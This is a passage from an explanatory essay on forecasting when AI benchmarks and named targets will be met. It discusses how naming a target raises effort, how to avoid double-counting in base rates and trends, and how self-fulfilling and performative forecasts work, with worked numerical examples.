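| Main example | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 33% |
| Extra effort helps little | 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.86 | 30% |
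| Extra effort helps a lot | 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.18 | 35% |
| Ten times the effort | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.16 | 36% |
| Somebody tries sooner, with no extra effort | 1 | – | 0.25 | 4.25 | 28% |
| Extra effort, but the same wait | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.20 | 28% |

Uncertainty about *k* has only a small effect on the forecast. Raising *k* from 0.2 to 0.8 adds just five percentage points, because task-specific work is less than a third of the original five years. The shorter wait saves nearly as much time as the extra effort, and it is often easier to estimate. A forecaster can ask who would pay for a demonstration and how long a serious attempt would take to organise.

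General progress also limits how large the adjustment can be. Even with unlimited effort and no waiting, the task would take 2.4 years, and the chance of success within two years would be 44%. A forecaster who adjusts further must assume that naming the task also speeds up general progress, and would need separate evidence for that.

### When to leave the forecast alone

Many forecasts already include the effect of naming. Suppose a forecaster finds that earlier famous benchmarks lasted a median of 3.45 years. Those benchmarks also drew extra effort and prompt attempts, so the forecaster should not shorten the figure again to account for naming. In the example, naming cut the time to 69% of its original length. Applying the same reduction to 3.45 years would give 2.38 years and raise the chance of reaching the target within two years from 33% to 44%. But 2.38 years is slightly less than general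 progress alone requires, so the second cut contradicts the forecaster's own assumptions.

If the base rate comes from famous benchmarks and the new task is obscure, the forecaster should lengthen the estimate rather than shorten it.

Base rates from forecasting websites need particular care, because the questions there tend to be about subjects that keen forecasters find interesting. Leaving out unsettled questions creates another bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who saw it in a list of settled questions in 2025 could have known the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

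For AI targets, the same bias usually inflates the success rate. Suppose ten targets were named in 2024, each with a 2030 deadline. If machines have reached three of them by the end of 2026, only those three are settled, and a list of settled questions will show a 100% success rate. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. A forecaster estimating how long targets last should likewise count every target named in a given year, including the unmet ones.

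A trend line can also include the effect of naming a benchmark as a target. The rise in SWE-bench Verified scores before 2025 already reflected companies' efforts to raise them, which Epoch AI notes was some people's job. A forecaster who extended the trend and then raised the forecast to account for those efforts would have counted them twice. This may help explain why the median forecast was too high, though forecasters also gave other arguments for fast progress. On the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, some forecasters made the opposite mistake and relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend.

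Adjusting a trend makes sense only if the amount of attention is about to change. The multiplier *m* should compare the expected effort on the benchmark with the effort behind the existing trend, not with the effort on an obscure test. If a new prize is likely to double the effort on an old benchmark, *m* should be 2.

Targets that have resisted serious attempts for a long time need little or no adjustment. Good teams already know about them, so another announcement will bring in few people, and repeated failure suggests that success depends on general progress. If the forecaster can't identify anyone who would plausibly start work because of the announcement, *m* is 1. If a powerful new method appears, the forecaster should reduce the estimate for general progress and leave *m* unchanged.

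### Features that change the adjustment

| Feature of the target | Adjustment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can score attempts | Larger | Teams can test many ideas at once, and AI agents can do some of the work |
| Training data is cheap | Larger | A small budget pays for much of the task-specific work |
| Success brings prestige | Larger | More people join in, and companies want to show a result |
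| Current systems can nearly do it | Larger | Naming affects most of the remaining time |
| Success requires new hardware | Smaller | Teams have to build, test and rebuild in sequence |

Automatic scoring can make progress cheap. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, ten improvements would cost about $25,000, which a modest prize or a company's publicity budget could cover. Later improvements will probably cost more as people use up the easy ideas.

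METR used the contest to illustrate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget below which AI agents can improve a result more cheaply than people can. As the horizon rises, the effort on an automatically scored target could multiply within days, without anyone hiring a researcher. Estimates of *m* based on contests between people may then be much too low.

Easily obtained data helped a good deal with the Winograd schemas. The effect of prestige is harder to judge, because a prestigious target may already have all the attention it can get. Prestige should help most just after the target becomes famous.

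Naming a task raises its chance of success by a given date much more when the task is nearly solved, even if naming saves the same amount of time. Suppose the task in the example needed only 0.4 years of general progress instead of 2.4. Naming would still save 1.55 years, but it would raise the chance of success within two years from 37% to 62%. If the task needed ten years of general progress, naming would raise the chance only from 10% to 12%. Designers tend to name tasks that machines can nearly do, so a forecaster should judge how near a task is from the best current results, not from its having been named.

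Hardware slows progress because some steps have to wait for others. A team that needs a slimmer robot hand must design it, have it made, fit it and then train the robot to use it. Extra programmers can do little to shorten the manufacturing. For such targets, the forecaster should use a low *k* or set a minimum time for the task-specific work.

### Forecast the underlying ability separately

A forecast for a list of chores needs adjusting before it can be used to predict when robots will be useful around the house. The delay before someone films a robot doing the chores doesn't matter here, because the ability exists whether or not anyone has filmed it. Only part of the work on the listed chores makes robots more useful in general, since some of it goes into the exact objects, format or scoring rule.

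Suppose the wider ability would take six years without a named target, four for general progress and two for more specific work. If naming a target quadruples the effort on it, but only a quarter of the added effort helps with the wider ability, the useful effort rises by a factor of 1.75. With a *k* of 0.5, the specific work then takes about 1.5 years instead of two. This shortens the total by about six months, compared with more than 18 months for the target itself, and raises the chance that the ability arrives within two years only from 21% to 22%.

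A forecaster has to guess what share of the benefit carries over beyond the target, but can look for evidence. If systems trained for the target also do better on similar tests that nobody has publicised, the share should be larger. If researchers left other necessary work to chase the target, it could bring no wider benefit or even cause a delay.

The same reasoning applies after a target is met. A forecaster who expected a named target to be met in about 3.45 years learns little about general progress if that happens on time. A forecaster who ignored the effect of naming and expected five years may wrongly conclude that AI as a whole is ahead of schedule and shorten all their other forecasts.

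### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can itself draw attention to a target. The sociologist Robert Merton illustrated the general problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imagined sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

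Merton warned that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake. Suppose a forecast that machines will pass a test next year persuades a laboratory to assign a team to it, and the team succeeds. The forecast will look accurate, even though machines might not have passed the test for years if nobody had published the forecast.

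To judge whether a forecast caused an outcome, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If a laboratory would have passed a test next year even after reading a forecast that it would take ten years, the forecast didn't cause the success. This is hard to establish from one case, so Biggs favours experiments. In a well-known type, researchers tell a teacher that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, have unusual potential, then compare their results with their classmates' at the end of the year. Researchers could test AI forecasts in a similar way by preparing honest forecasts for many targets and publishing a random half of them.

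According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the activity it predicted and so turn out wrong. Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) showed in 1954 that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it.

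Suppose that laboratories work harder when they believe success is near. If a forecaster publishes an estimate of *x* years, the laboratories succeed after 3 + 0.2*x* years. A forecast of five years leads to success in four, and a forecast of four years leads to success in 3.8, so both are wrong. The only correct forecast is 3.75 years, because 3 + 0.2 × 3.75 = 3.75.

A correct forecast can also exist when people's reaction works against the forecast. Suppose an early date makes most teams give up because they expect a rival to win, so that a published forecast of *x* years leads to success after 6 − 0.5*x* years. A forecast of two years then leads to success after five, but a forecast of four years is correct. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) restates the general result that most self-defeating public predictions still leave room for at least one correct one.

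The proof requires a small change in the forecast to have only a small effect on the outcome. This might not hold if, for example, a government will halt work on a dangerous ability when the published chance of reaching it within two years is above 50%. If the published chance is 50% or less, work continues and the true chance is 70%, but if it is higher, work stops and the true chance is 10%, so no published number is correct.

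*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Computer scientists study this problem as "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which someone fits a model to data and using the model changes the data. In the laboratory example, a forecaster who repeats this loop, publishing 5, then 4, then 3.8, will get steadily closer to 3.75. AI forecasters can rarely repeat the loop, because a target can be reached for the first time only once.

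*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster with enough past cases can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when people react abruptly, though the forecaster may have to choose partly at random. In the example of the government halt, a forecaster who published 50% two-thirds of the time and 51% otherwise would see success in half of all cases, almost exactly the average forecast. But the true chance of success would be 70% after a forecast of 50%, and 10% after a forecast of 51%.

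Perdomo points out that such forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be useless. Suppose a published forecast of 50% leaves laboratories undecided, so that each target has a 50% chance of being met, while a confident forecast in either direction would come true. Someone who always publishes 50% will match the outcomes perfectly on average but won't help anyone tell which targets will be met.

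### When a published forecast is likely to matter

Most AI forecasts probably have no measurable effect on their targets. No laboratory is likely to have planned around the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, for example. A forecast is more likely to matter if the people who could do the task read it and find it surprising. They must also be able to act on it before the deadline.

AI meets some of these conditions unusually well. A few companies control most of the computing, and they can redirect it in hours. A rumour set OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and a believable forecast that a rival was about to solve it might have had much the same effect. A forecast about robot hands can't speed up work as quickly, because factories can't deliver new motors within a week.

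Pessimistic forecasts can also affect progress. Specialists' pessimism about the Riemann hypothesis, for example, may have helped keep it unsolved. Whether this was a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on Biggs's question of whether the outcome would have been different if the specialists had been more hopeful. If they had still lacked the methods, the hypothesis might have remained unsolved anyway.

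Publishing a forecast is less likely to change the pace of general progress, because thousands of people contribute to that progress for many different reasons. It can much more easily affect when one cheap, automatically scored test is passed, because a single team can make the forecast come true. For such a test, the forecaster could give two dates, one assuming that nobody reacts and one assuming that a leading laboratory takes up the target. If the dates are only a few weeks apart, the forecaster can ignore the effect of publication.
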